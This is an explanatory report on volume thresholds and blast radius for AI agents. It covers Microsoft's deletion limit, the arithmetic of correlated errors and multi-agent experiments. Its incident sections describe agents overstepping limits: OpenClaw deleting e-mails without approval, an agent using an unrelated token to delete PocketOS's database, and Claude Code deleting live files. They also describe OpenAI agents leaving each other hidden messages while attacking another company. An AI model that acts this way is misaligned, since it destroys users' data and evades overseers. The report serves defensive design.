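# Volume thresholds and blast radius: when many safe AI actions need human approval

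## What a volume threshold is for

A volume threshold limits how much an automated system can do in total without a person's approval. Payment companies, securities traders and operators of large computer systems have relied on such limits for years. They now matter for artificial intelligence too, because companies are letting AI systems make payments, send messages and delete files, and an action that is harmless once can do damage when a system repeats it forty thousand times in an afternoon.

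There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that agents commonly plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal set by a user. Most current agents run on a large language model and interact with the outside world through tools, which are functions the model can call to look up a record, send an e-mail or move money. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available tools by what they do. Measured by downloads, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of all use between November 2024 and February 2026.

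An action is one change that an agent makes in the world, such as deleting one e-mail or paying one invoice. A single tool call can contain many actions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent named OpenClaw to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing further until told. The inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait. Willison (2026) reproduced a screenshot of the commands that followed, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue told the agent to stop three times from a phone, then ran to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of e-mails, so a count of commands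 would have badly understated what the agent was doing.

The usual protection is a per-action check, a rule that judges each action alone. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rules can allow a tool, forbid it, or make the program ask the user first. Such checks are indispensable where one action can do great harm. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The harm came from what the agent deleted, so the natural protection is a rule about deleting production databases. A limit on the number of deletions would probably have stopped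 the agent too late.

A per-action check has no information about the other actions. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, decides how much freedom to give its IT support agent by scoring each type of request for severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Password resets score well, so the agent handles them without an engineer, but the score doesn't account for the number of resets in an hour.

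Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a case where that omission is expensive. Fifty purchasing agents work for one company. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerates $250,000 of exposure, meaning money it could not recover, over a trading day. An alert about a supplier's prices then gives all the agents a reason to buy at once. In all 300 runs, every purchase passed its own check, yet the company's exposure exceeded the limit, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. The same checks kept exposure within the limit when there were ten agents, but with a thousand it reached 48 times the limit. Mohammadi's explanation is that "no per-call gate can see the running sum", which holds whatever the simulation assumes about prices and demand, although the multiples depend on those assumptions.

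Refining a rule that checks single actions does not help, because the rule never receives the running total, meaning the count or sum of actions so far. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, call per-action authorisation the dominant safeguard for agents and reject its assumption that a sequence is approved if each step is. Their main proof concerns a harder problem, a kind of privacy leak that can be detected only by comparing two separate runs of an agent. A cumulative limit is more tractable because, in their classification, a monitor that follows a single run can enforce it by keeping a running total to compare with the limit.

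A volume threshold adds an approval requirement without changing the agent's permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define a permission as a specific allowed operation and an approval as an explicit confirmation by a user or reviewer. An agent may have permission for every action it proposes and still need approval for the next one because of how many came before it.

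### Blast radius

The blast radius of a bomb is the distance within which the explosion does damage. Engineers who run large computer systems borrowed the phrase for the extent of a failure, and DSHR's Blog (2021) still put it in quotation marks when describing an outage at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon was already limiting the extent of failures in 2008, when it divided its data centres into separate zones so that a power cut or software error in one would leave the others running, and its engineers often introduce changes one zone at a time for the same reason (All Things Distributed, *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS*, 2018). Chaos engineers cause small failures on purpose to find a system's weak points. Their field's manifesto, Principles of Chaos, includes the rule "Minimize Blast Radius", which requires them to contain the effects of their experiments.

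For agents, blast radius has come to mean something easier to count. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines it as the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope. That definition works for deleting a database. But when an agent repeats a small action, the scope of one action is a poor measure of the total damage, and a more useful measure is the most damage the agent can do before something stops it. This report uses blast radius in that wider sense, which depends as much on what stops the agent as on the agent itself.

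Engineers can reduce blast radius in several ways. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested containment, in which an agent runs inside a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer) with restricted access to files and the network, rate limits on requests and a spending cap. The sandbox and access restrictions determine what the agent can reach. Only the rate limits and spending cap affect how often it acts on things it is supposed to reach, and a volume threshold is the same kind of control.

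### Microsoft's limit on deletions

Microsoft Entra Connect, a program that involves no AI, has a volume threshold that many organisations already run, often without having chosen it. The program copies a company's staff directory from the company's own servers to Microsoft's cloud, where the copy determines who can sign in. The directory is a database with an entry, or "object", for each user and group. Administrators sort the objects into organisational units, often one for each department, and select which units to copy. If an object disappears from the directory or is moved outside the selected units, the program deletes its counterpart in the cloud.

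Under that rule, a small mistake can do a lot of damage. Microsoft gives three typical examples: an administrator unselects a whole unit, moves or deletes everything in a unit, or renames a unit so that its contents drop out of scope. In each case, the program turns one person's change into hundreds of deletions, all correct by its own rules, so a check on each deletion would find nothing wrong.

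The protection is on by default, with a limit of 500. The program lists the pending deletions first, and if there are more than 500, it stops before deleting anything, whereas a simple cap would let the first 500 through. The administrator then gets an e-mail saying that the export, the step that writes changes to the cloud, has stopped because it reached the accidental delete threshold. The server's log shows how far the pending deletions exceeded the limit. Microsoft's sample entry shows 100 pending deletions against a limit lowered to 50.

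The administrator can now list the pending deletions and open each one. If the deletions are a mistake, the administrator puts the objects back in scope and runs a full synchronisation. If they are intended, the administrator turns the protection off with one command, runs the export, and turns it back on with another. Microsoft advises organisations that often delete in bulk to raise the limit, for instance to 1,000, rather than leave the protection off.

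Approving deletions this way leaves no limit in place while the protection is off, so a deletion added to the list after the review goes through with the rest. A related Microsoft service, which creates and removes accounts in other applications, uses a narrower approval. The administrator clicks "Allow deletes", and the service deletes the objects that triggered the stop.

A volume threshold can stop intended changes as well as accidents, because a count cannot distinguish a reorganisation from a mistake. Both are held until someone checks. Wesselius (2016) describes an early case in *deletion threshold in office 365 or azure ad connect*. Wesselius had unselected units containing over 600 users and expected those users to disappear from the cloud, but they all stayed. Wesselius forced a synchronisation, ran a full one and restarted the server before noticing a status line showing that the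 deletions had exceeded the threshold. The deletions were intended, so the stop was a false alarm that wasted some of the administrator's effort.

The limit of 500 counts only deleted objects. An administrator who accidentally removes a thousand people from a group has changed one object and deleted none, so the limit does not apply, even though those people may lose every service they could reach through the group. Microsoft's *Accidental delete prevention*, the guide to a sister product, Cloud Sync, describes a similar gap. Protection set up for groups stops the deletion of a group but not of its members, whom the administrator must protect separately. The service with the "Allow deletes" button sensibly counts disabled accounts as well as deleted ones, since either change locks the user out.

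The limit can also miss deletions spread over time because its window, the period over which a running total accumulates before it resets, is short. Microsoft's *How to prevent accidental deletions* explains that the program runs every 30 minutes, so the limit applies to the deletions of one half-hour. A fault that produced 500 deletions in every run would never trigger it and could remove 24,000 objects in a day. The default also doesn't adjust to the size of the organisation. A company with 300 employees could lose every account at once and stay under 500, so Microsoft tells administrators to set the number to suit their organisation.

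### An agent that closes dormant accounts

Microsoft's program has the advantage of starting with the whole list, which an agent usually doesn't have. Suppose a company has an agent that closes dormant customer accounts. The agent takes the accounts one at a time, looks up the last sign-in, the balance and any open orders, and closes the account if it decides the customer has left. Its error rate, the probability that one action is wrong, is 0.1%, so on average it closes one account in a thousand that the customer was still using.

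On an ordinary day the agent closes 50 accounts. At an error rate of 0.001, that makes 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 mistakes a day, or about one every 20 days. When a customer complains, a clerk reopens the account, and nobody thinks of the agent as dangerous. If the company then has the agent clear a backlog of 40,000 accounts in an afternoon, the expected number of mistakes is 40,000 × 0.001 = 40, as many as it would make in 800 ordinary days. The total should be near 40 if the mistakes are unrelated, but a shared fault, one cause that makes many actions wrong together, could lead the agent to close thousands of active accounts that same afternoon.

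A per-action check would pass both the daily work and the clean-up, because the individual closures look the same. Requiring a person to approve all 40,000 closures, at half a minute each, would take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. IMDA also warns that people who must continuously oversee agents grow tired of alerts and start to trust the machine. A volume threshold reserves their attention for unusually large jobs. With a limit of 500 closures a day, the everyday work never needs approval, but the clean-up stops after 500 closures, when the expected number of mistakes is still only 0.5. Someone can then review what the agent has done and what it is about to do.

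The 500 here is borrowed from Microsoft and has no other justification. To replace it with a limit that fits this agent, the company's designer has to take six decisions, in this order:

1. What a wrong closure can damage, and how much of that loss remains after the clerk has reopened the account. This determines whether the threshold should count accounts, money or something else.
2. How large the total may grow before a person must approve.
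3. Which actions go into the running total, those of this agent alone or those of every agent that can close accounts, and over what window.
4. What happens at the limit: how much of the work stops, who decides, and whether the stop is a hard block, which the person at the screen cannot override, or a soft block, a warning that they can.
5. How to notice harmful activity that stays under the limit, including splitting, the division of one large operation into parts that each pass.
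6. How to test that the threshold still works, and who may change it.

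## Why the same error rate gives different outcomes

Suppose the agent that closes dormant accounts has exactly a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting any single closure wrong, though in practice the company has to estimate that rate. The outcome of an afternoon's work also depends on how many accounts the agent closes, whether its mistakes have a common cause, how fast the damage grows as mistakes accumulate, and whether the error rate stays the same when the workload grows.

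### More actions, more errors

Call the error rate p and the number of actions n. The expected number of errors is np, whether or not the errors have anything to do with one another. The chance of at least one error takes another step. If errors are independent, so that one wrong closure makes another neither more nor less likely, each closure is right with probability 1 − p. All n of them are then right with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, this gives:

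| Closures | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 40,000 | 40 | almost 100% |

An error rate of one in a thousand is an average, so the number of mistakes varies from batch to batch. A batch of 1,000 closures has a 37% chance of containing none and a 26% chance of containing two or more. With 40,000 closures in an afternoon, at least one mistake is virtually certain.

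If the agent does more work, its error rate must fall in proportion to keep the expected number of mistakes the same. To keep that number at 0.05 when closures rise from 50 to 40,000, the agent would need an error rate of 0.05 / 40,000, or one in 800,000. A company whose agent improves will probably also give it more to do. If the agent becomes ten times as accurate and gets a hundred times the work, it will make ten times as many mistakes on average.

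Suppose a clerk closes 20 accounts a day and gets one in a hundred wrong. Over the same 40,000 closures, the clerk would make 400 mistakes, ten times as many as the agent, so this section does not argue for giving the work back to people. But the clerk would take 2,000 working days, about eight years, and would make about one mistake a week. A complaint in the first month would give the company time to find out what the clerk was misreading and correct it. The agent would probably have made all 40 of its mistakes before the first complaint.

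### When errors have a common cause

Forty is an average, and how much the number of mistakes varies from one afternoon to the next depends on whether the errors are independent. The usual measures of spread are the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation. For n independent actions, each with error probability p, the variance is np(1 − p). With 40,000 closures that is 39.96, so the standard deviation is 6.3, and on about 95 afternoons in 100 the agent would make between 27 and 53 mistakes, a range a company could plan for.

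Suppose instead that the agent makes no errors of judgment, but on one afternoon in a hundred its sign-in record lacks all sign-ins from the mobile app. A tenth of the customers on the list use only the app, so on that afternoon they look dormant and the agent closes 4,000 active accounts. The error rate is still 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. The expected number of mistakes is still 0.01 × 4,000 = 40, but the standard deviation is about 400.

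A more general formula covers both cases:

Variance = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two actions. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent and the last bracket equals 1. At ρ = 1 the actions are either all correct or all wrong. In between, one error is evidence of others. If one closure is found to be wrong, the chance that any other is wrong rises from p to p + ρ(1 − p). In the mobile app example, ρ is about 0.1, so one confirmed mistake raises that chance from 0.1% to about 10%.

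The formula adds up a variance of p(1 − p) for each action and a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each ordered pair of actions. There are n actions but n(n − 1) pairs, which is why correlation matters so much more at high volume:

| ρ | Standard deviation, 50 closures (mean 0.05) | Standard deviation, 40,000 closures (mean 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 6.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 127 |
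| 0.1 | 0.54 | 400 |

A correlation of 0.001 would be almost impossible to notice in the agent's daily work, but it makes the spread more than six times as wide in the clean-up.

Even the standard deviation, about 400 mistakes, describes the app example poorly, because 99 afternoons in 100 have no mistakes and the other has 4,000. If the company rehearsed the clean-up on ten different afternoons, it would have a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes at all.

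Correlation between errors also determines how much harm a stop can prevent. Suppose the agent stops at the limit of 500 closures, and a reviewer checks 100 of them before deciding whether it may continue. If errors are independent, the reviewer will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten, and the agent will go on to make nearly all of its 40 mistakes. If the app's sign-ins are missing, about 50 of the first 500 closures are wrong and the reviewer's sample contains about ten of them. Catching those errors lets about 3,950 other customers keep their accounts. A volume threshold therefore protects mainly against shared faults, and only if the reviewer checks a source other than the faulty record. A reviewer who used the same sign-in data would see only dormant accounts and approve.

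### Copies of one model

The fault in the app example was in the data, but errors can also share a cause in the model. If the company ran 40 agents in parallel to finish sooner, it would probably give them all the same model and instructions. If one agent then misunderstood something, the others probably would too.

Stein points out that many agents run on the same language models, so a single bad update could make agents fail together across financial systems or critical infrastructure. Stein also expects agents' actions to be more correlated than those of the people they replace, because the models have similar training. However, Stein describes these structural risks as mostly theoretical so far.

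Anthropic also treats scale as a reason for caution in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave. If Claude discovers during a task that the business it is working for seems to be committing fraud, one reason to be cautious is that Claude's errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct than one person's. Elsewhere, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

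That description fits account closures well. If an agent decides that one customer with a small balance and no sign-in for a year has abandoned the account, it will probably decide the same about every such customer on the list. This is a reason to expect correlated errors, but it doesn't show how correlated they are.

An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of giving every agent the same input. Nine agents each requested one of two resources, A or B, or waited. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B, so nine identical choices would always leave work undone. Each agent's prompt included one of 24 numbers. In one condition, all nine agents in a group got the same number. In the other, each agent in a group got a different number. Both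 conditions used the same full set of prompts, so only the grouping differed.

One model's agents chose A about equally often whether the numbers within a group differed (158 times out of 216) or matched (160 times). But when the numbers differed, choices varied enough within groups for nine of the 24 groups to complete every job. The result depends on that particular set of numbers, and choosing a resource is not the same as closing the wrong account. Still, it illustrates how, as the formula describes, the average can stay almost the same while the similarity between agents in a group changes what the group achieves.

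Agents can also influence one another. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. The agents left each other hidden messages in file names inside a compromised system, and one reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing it. Anderson concludes that when one instance of a model starts to misbehave in a particular situation, others are likely to follow. The behaviour may spread from agent to agent, or many agents may meet the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository.

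It is unclear how much the OpenAI agents influenced one another. Anderson notes that they would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some may have needed little encouragement. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the evaluation, so the case is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

Anderson recommends that a monitor run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. Suppose the company adds a second AI system that checks each closure and catches nine mistakes in ten. It reduces 40 mistakes to four if its errors are unrelated to the agent's, but it may let all 4,000 through if it runs on the same model and reads the same sign-in record.

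None of this evidence gives a value of ρ for an agent that closes accounts. But even a correlation of 0.001 would account for most of the variance at 40,000 closures, so a designer who assumes that errors are independent needs a good reason.

### When damage grows faster than the number of errors

A later mistake may do more damage than the first, because the same few people have to repair them all. Suppose the company's clerks can reopen 40 accounts a day, and every customer with a wrongly closed account complains at once. After 40 wrong closures, each customer waits a day, for a total of 40 customer-days. After 4,000, the clerks need 100 days, and customers wait a total of 40 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 202,000 customer-days. A hundred times as many mistakes cause 5,050 times as much waiting, and some of the customers at the back of the queue will surely have left for good.

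This makes shared faults cause more waiting on average, as well as making them less predictable. With independent errors, the company can expect a little over 40 customer-days of waiting from the clean-up. With a 1% chance of 4,000 wrong closures, it can expect 0.01 × 202,000 = 2,020 customer-days, nearly fifty times as much, although the expected number of mistakes is 40 in both cases. The two averages would be the same if waiting grew only in proportion to the number of mistakes.

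A shared resource that runs out can have a similar effect. The first agents to draw on a budget do no harm, but later ones take money or capacity that somebody else needed, as happened with Mohammadi's fifty purchasing agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well agents share such a resource when each works for a different person.

The study uses 77 scenarios in four settings. In the first, four to sixteen researchers each ask an agent to run a queue of computing jobs overnight, and all the jobs share one budget of tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure use. In the second, programmers' agents try to get corrections into a piece of software before its release, but the test machines cannot process them all in time. In the third, a clinic is fully booked, so an agent that finds a slot for an urgent patient has to move and rebook a routine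 patient. In the fourth, personal assistants fill a shared food order or arrange a group trip. Current models could handle any one of these requests by itself.

The researchers gave the same requests to a team, with one agent for each user, and to a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. They normally ran each scenario 20 times with each arrangement. For the token budget and the software release, they scored the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible result within the limits, so a group lost no points for scarcity alone. For the clinic, they measured how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the routine patient got a new one. The results for two of Anthropic's models, with team members able to message each other, were:

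| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the researchers checked whether the final order or booking respected one user's explicit request, such as wanting only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

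The token budget produced the largest losses. In one scenario, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million, so somebody had to decide which jobs to leave out. Without a way to send messages, the teams achieved only 7% of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Larger teams tended to score worse, and their low scores were most closely associated with using tokens on work that never finished. Those tokens couldn't be recovered, and another job may have needed them to finish.

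The software release failed in a milder way, because the teams often merged less valuable corrections before more valuable ones. Paliskara and colleagues compared pairs of corrections that made it into the release and found that the teams had merged the more valuable one first in 19% to 49% of pairs, while the coordinator did so in 97% to 100%.

These experiments compare one agent with many while demand stays the same, so they do not measure how damage rises with each extra action. The losses are also not inevitable. In the clinic, teams that could not exchange messages usually did at least as well as teams that could, perhaps partly because their agents could still read shared patient notes. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator. In the token budget experiment, the researchers added a lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its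 own and was instructed to create the most value overall. Teams with any version of the lead did better than leaderless teams at every team size.

The lead's success suggests that much of the trouble came from having no agent responsible for the total. A volume threshold on the shared budget would give a person that responsibility once spending reached the limit. It would not help with agents that do too little, which were common in the larger teams. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol, one of OpenAI's models. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole decline.

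### When volume raises the error rate

In the formula np, the agent's error rate is fixed, but an agent that works well on a small job may work badly on a large one. Summer Yue discovered this when OpenClaw began deleting e-mails without approval.

Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said the instruction to wait had worked on this "toy inbox", but her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent lost the instruction.

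A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Its instructions, the conversation and the e-mails it has read must all fit in that window. When the window is nearly full, the program that runs the agent replaces older text with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model carries on without it. A small inbox never fills the window, so a test on one cannot reveal the problem.

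The lost instruction explains why the agent did not wait, but it may not explain everything else the agent did. Another user suggested that OpenClaw might have had separate instructions to be proactive. Yue had already deleted all the ones that were easy to find, and admitted not knowing whether any remained. The size of the job may also have changed the agent's method. In the screenshot that Willison described, one command searches for at most 20 messages, and the agent labelled the later bulk deletion "Nuclear option". When an agent switches from single messages to bulk commands, it no longer judges each message, and its error rate can change abruptly.

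Fortune (2026) reported that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The mistake is easy to make because companies normally test an agent on a small job before trusting it with a large one. The test gives an error rate for small jobs, and the same rate over a much larger number of actions produces many more errors.

The account-closing agent could fail in the same way. Suppose its instructions forbid it to close any account with an open order, and 5% of the accounts in the backlog have one. Each account adds 500 tokens to the agent's 200,000-token context window, so the window is full after 400 accounts. On ordinary days the agent starts with an empty window each morning and stops at 50 accounts, but in the clean-up it reaches 400 within minutes. If the summary then omits the rule about open orders, the agent will wrongly close about 5% of the remaining 39,600 accounts, or 1,980, when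 the company expected 40 mistakes in all. The higher volume has both raised the error rate and given these errors a single cause. A limit of 500 closures would stop the agent 100 accounts after it lost the rule, with about five of them wrongly closed.

*Worse Together* found that groups of personal assistants respected a user's special request more often when it was in the context window of the agent that acted. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that completed it. But the message was in that agent's context when it acted in only 47% to 67% of runs. The group respected the request 56% to 68% of the time when the message was in context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it was not. These figures show an association, and the runs may have differed in other ways.

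Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies. Written rules against overriding other agents and checking out early helped the Claude teams somewhat, but the teams still did much worse than the coordinator. The researchers also reran cases that had failed. With nothing changed, 46% of the Opus 5 teams and 30% of the Sonnet 5 teams respected the request on the rerun. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made hardly any difference. Having the software block checkout until the agent had read all its messages raised the figures to 73% and 62%. With notes on individual items and acknowledgements from the items' owners as well, the figures were 79% and 72%, though the further gain may be due to chance.

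Yue's instruction to wait was also an approval requirement, but it existed only in the conversation, where a large enough inbox could push it out. A volume threshold written into an agent's instructions could be lost the same way, most likely during the large jobs it is meant to stop. The company should therefore keep the running total and enforce the limit in separate software that the agent cannot change.

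## Measuring the blast radius of an action

Software that enforces a volume threshold needs something to add up. To find out what that should be, the designer can take each tool the agent is able to use and answer five questions about it:

1. How many things can one call change, including things that depend on the ones it changes directly?
2. In what unit does the damage come: records, money, people or machines?
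3. How much of the damage can someone undo, and at what cost?
4. How fast can the agent make the calls?
5. How long does a mistake go unnoticed?

The designer should answer these questions before the agent starts work, because the agent may not notice that a job has become dangerously large. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) cut off recorded agent runs at a risky point, changed one feature of the situation and asked language models for the next action. When only the number of people or things affected changed, the models acted unsafely in 14 of 78 cases that they had handled safely before the change.

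### What one call can touch

A call's arguments, the values the agent fills in, often determine how much the call can change. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels each tool with the resources it reads and writes. A tool that updates a calendar event touches only the event whose number the agent supplies, but if nobody knows that number in advance, the label covers every event. The same cautious rule works for blast radius. When Summer Yue's agent issued a command to trash everything older than a certain date, the blast radius would count as the whole inbox until someone ran the search and counted the results.

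Some tools have no useful upper limit on how much a single call can affect. A shell, which runs any command the agent types, can change one file or all of them. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, rates each tool by whether its effects are reversible and whether they have a limit fixed in advance. It rates the shell as having neither property, so by default a person reviews every call. Such tools are becoming more common. Stein attributes the growth in tools that change things to general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a whole computer or browser. Designers have to limit these tools from outside. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage.

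Shang and colleagues separate the number of things an action touches directly from the number of systems and people that depend on those things. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 28 February 2017 illustrates the difference. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an engineer investigating a slow billing process in S3, the company's storage service, entered a command to take a few servers out of use. One of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended. Some of them supported the index, which holds the location of every stored object in the region, and others supported the system that finds space for new objects.

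Both systems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. AWS had not restarted the index completely in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than expected. Meanwhile, S3 could not serve requests, and other AWS services that relied on it failed too. The page where AWS reports outages also depended on S3, so AWS could not update it properly for two hours. S3 was back to normal after four hours and 17 minutes.

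Counting commands would have given a total of one. Counting servers would have been more informative, but the harm did not grow in proportion to the number removed. AWS designs S3 to lose a good deal of capacity with little effect on customers, and problems start when too little remains. AWS therefore changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a system below its minimum required capacity. The second change is based on remaining capacity, which is a better measure of danger here than the number of servers removed.

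The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 also came from a single command. Crane, the company's founder, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane's coding agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so one call removed both.

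The deletion involved one call and one volume, so counting either would have given a total of one. Only a count of the volume's contents, such as bookings or customer records, would have shown how much was being deleted. Software that made this count in advance, as Microsoft's deletion limit does, could have held the call for approval, but Railway's software would have needed information about what its customers kept in their volumes. Counting only after each call would have been too late, because this single call deleted everything in the volume.

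A volume threshold therefore has to count effects, and a single very large effect also needs a per-action check. Crane suggests requiring a person to type a storage volume's name before deleting it, in a step that an agent cannot complete by itself.

### What someone can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each:

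| Class | Recovery | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
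| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without explicit authorisation |

The pre-approved budget in R2 is a volume threshold under another name.

Restoring the exact state that existed before an action requires three things. Someone must have recorded the whole earlier state. The agent, or the person it works for, must have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state, which is why deleting a message does not undo sending it.

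An undo command can fail even when an earlier copy exists. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the saved copy. In all four test files, this removed both the agent's edit and the other person's work. A merge that compared the versions kept the later work, but it left the decision to a person when both edits were on the same line. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more later work an undo can destroy.

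Whether an action can be undone also depends on the software or interface the agent uses. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, Safari did not, and none of the three restored text from a richer editor. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume on the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent at PocketOS used Railway's API, where the same deletion took effect immediately. Railway (2026) has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

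The labels that come with tools are a poor substitute for this kind of check. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, of which 203 change something, and judged 115 of those 203 irreversible. Their class differed from the one implied by the tool's built-in labels for 118 of the 481 tools where they could compare the two. Their own classes are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original class, and 67 of the other 73 were higher. The sample over-represented the middle classes, so overall agreement may be better. But since people who helped write the definitions can disagree this often, a designer who hesitates between two classes should choose the higher one.

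### Residual loss

Residual loss is the loss that remains after people have recovered everything they can, including the cost of the recovery. If a company pays $1,000 to the wrong supplier, gets $900 back and spends $50 recovering it, its residual loss is $150.

At PocketOS, the residual loss looked far worse on the first day than it turned out to be. Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old, and spent a day helping customers, mostly car rental firms, rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Drivers were arriving to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane also expected matching the billing records to the restored database to take weeks. But Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and by 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted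 company's entire database* (2026).

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. The rental firms lost a day or more of their weekend to disruption and emergency work, but without the recovery they could have lost three months of bookings. Crane had no assurance that the data would be recovered. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. A designer should count only on recoveries that somebody has tested.

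### How far an agent gets before someone stops it

Detection lag is the time from the first wrong action until someone or something stops the agent. It includes the time it takes to notice the problem, to understand it and to make the stop work. Yue, for example, noticed the deletions quickly but could not stop them from a phone. At a steady rate, the speed rule is:

Actions completed before a stop = rate × detection lag

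In a case from September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The post has disappeared, but InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) preserves many of its details. The developer had asked the agent to copy some files, correct the copies and test them without changing the originals. It was the last of 11 repair jobs, and the first ten had gone well.

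This job involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. During the clean-up, the agent mistook the junctions for ordinary folders and followed them to the developer's live files. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which the developer wanted only about 7,300 deleted.

The 48,218 live files disappeared in 103 seconds, an average of about 468 a second. If a person had reacted in 30 seconds, which would be quick, about 14,000 files would already have been gone. To lose fewer than 500, the developer would have had to stop the agent within about one second.

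Nobody stopped the agent. It finished the clean-up and only then told the developer that it had broken something. When the detection lag is longer than the job, the agent finishes everything within its reach. The speed rule therefore needs a ceiling, because the number of actions cannot exceed the number of things available to act on.

The mistake also reached the backup. Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files, could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. Crane called PocketOS's backups "a copy in the same blast radius as the original", which describes this case equally well.

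Reducing either the rate of actions or the lag before a stop reduces the number of actions taken. AWS made its tool remove servers more slowly. A volume threshold reduces the lag, because the software stops the agent at a set number of actions whether or not anybody is watching. A limit of 500 deletions would have stopped the clean-up in about a second. It would also have interrupted the 7,300 deletions that the developer wanted, but an unnecessary question does much less harm than losing 48,000 files.

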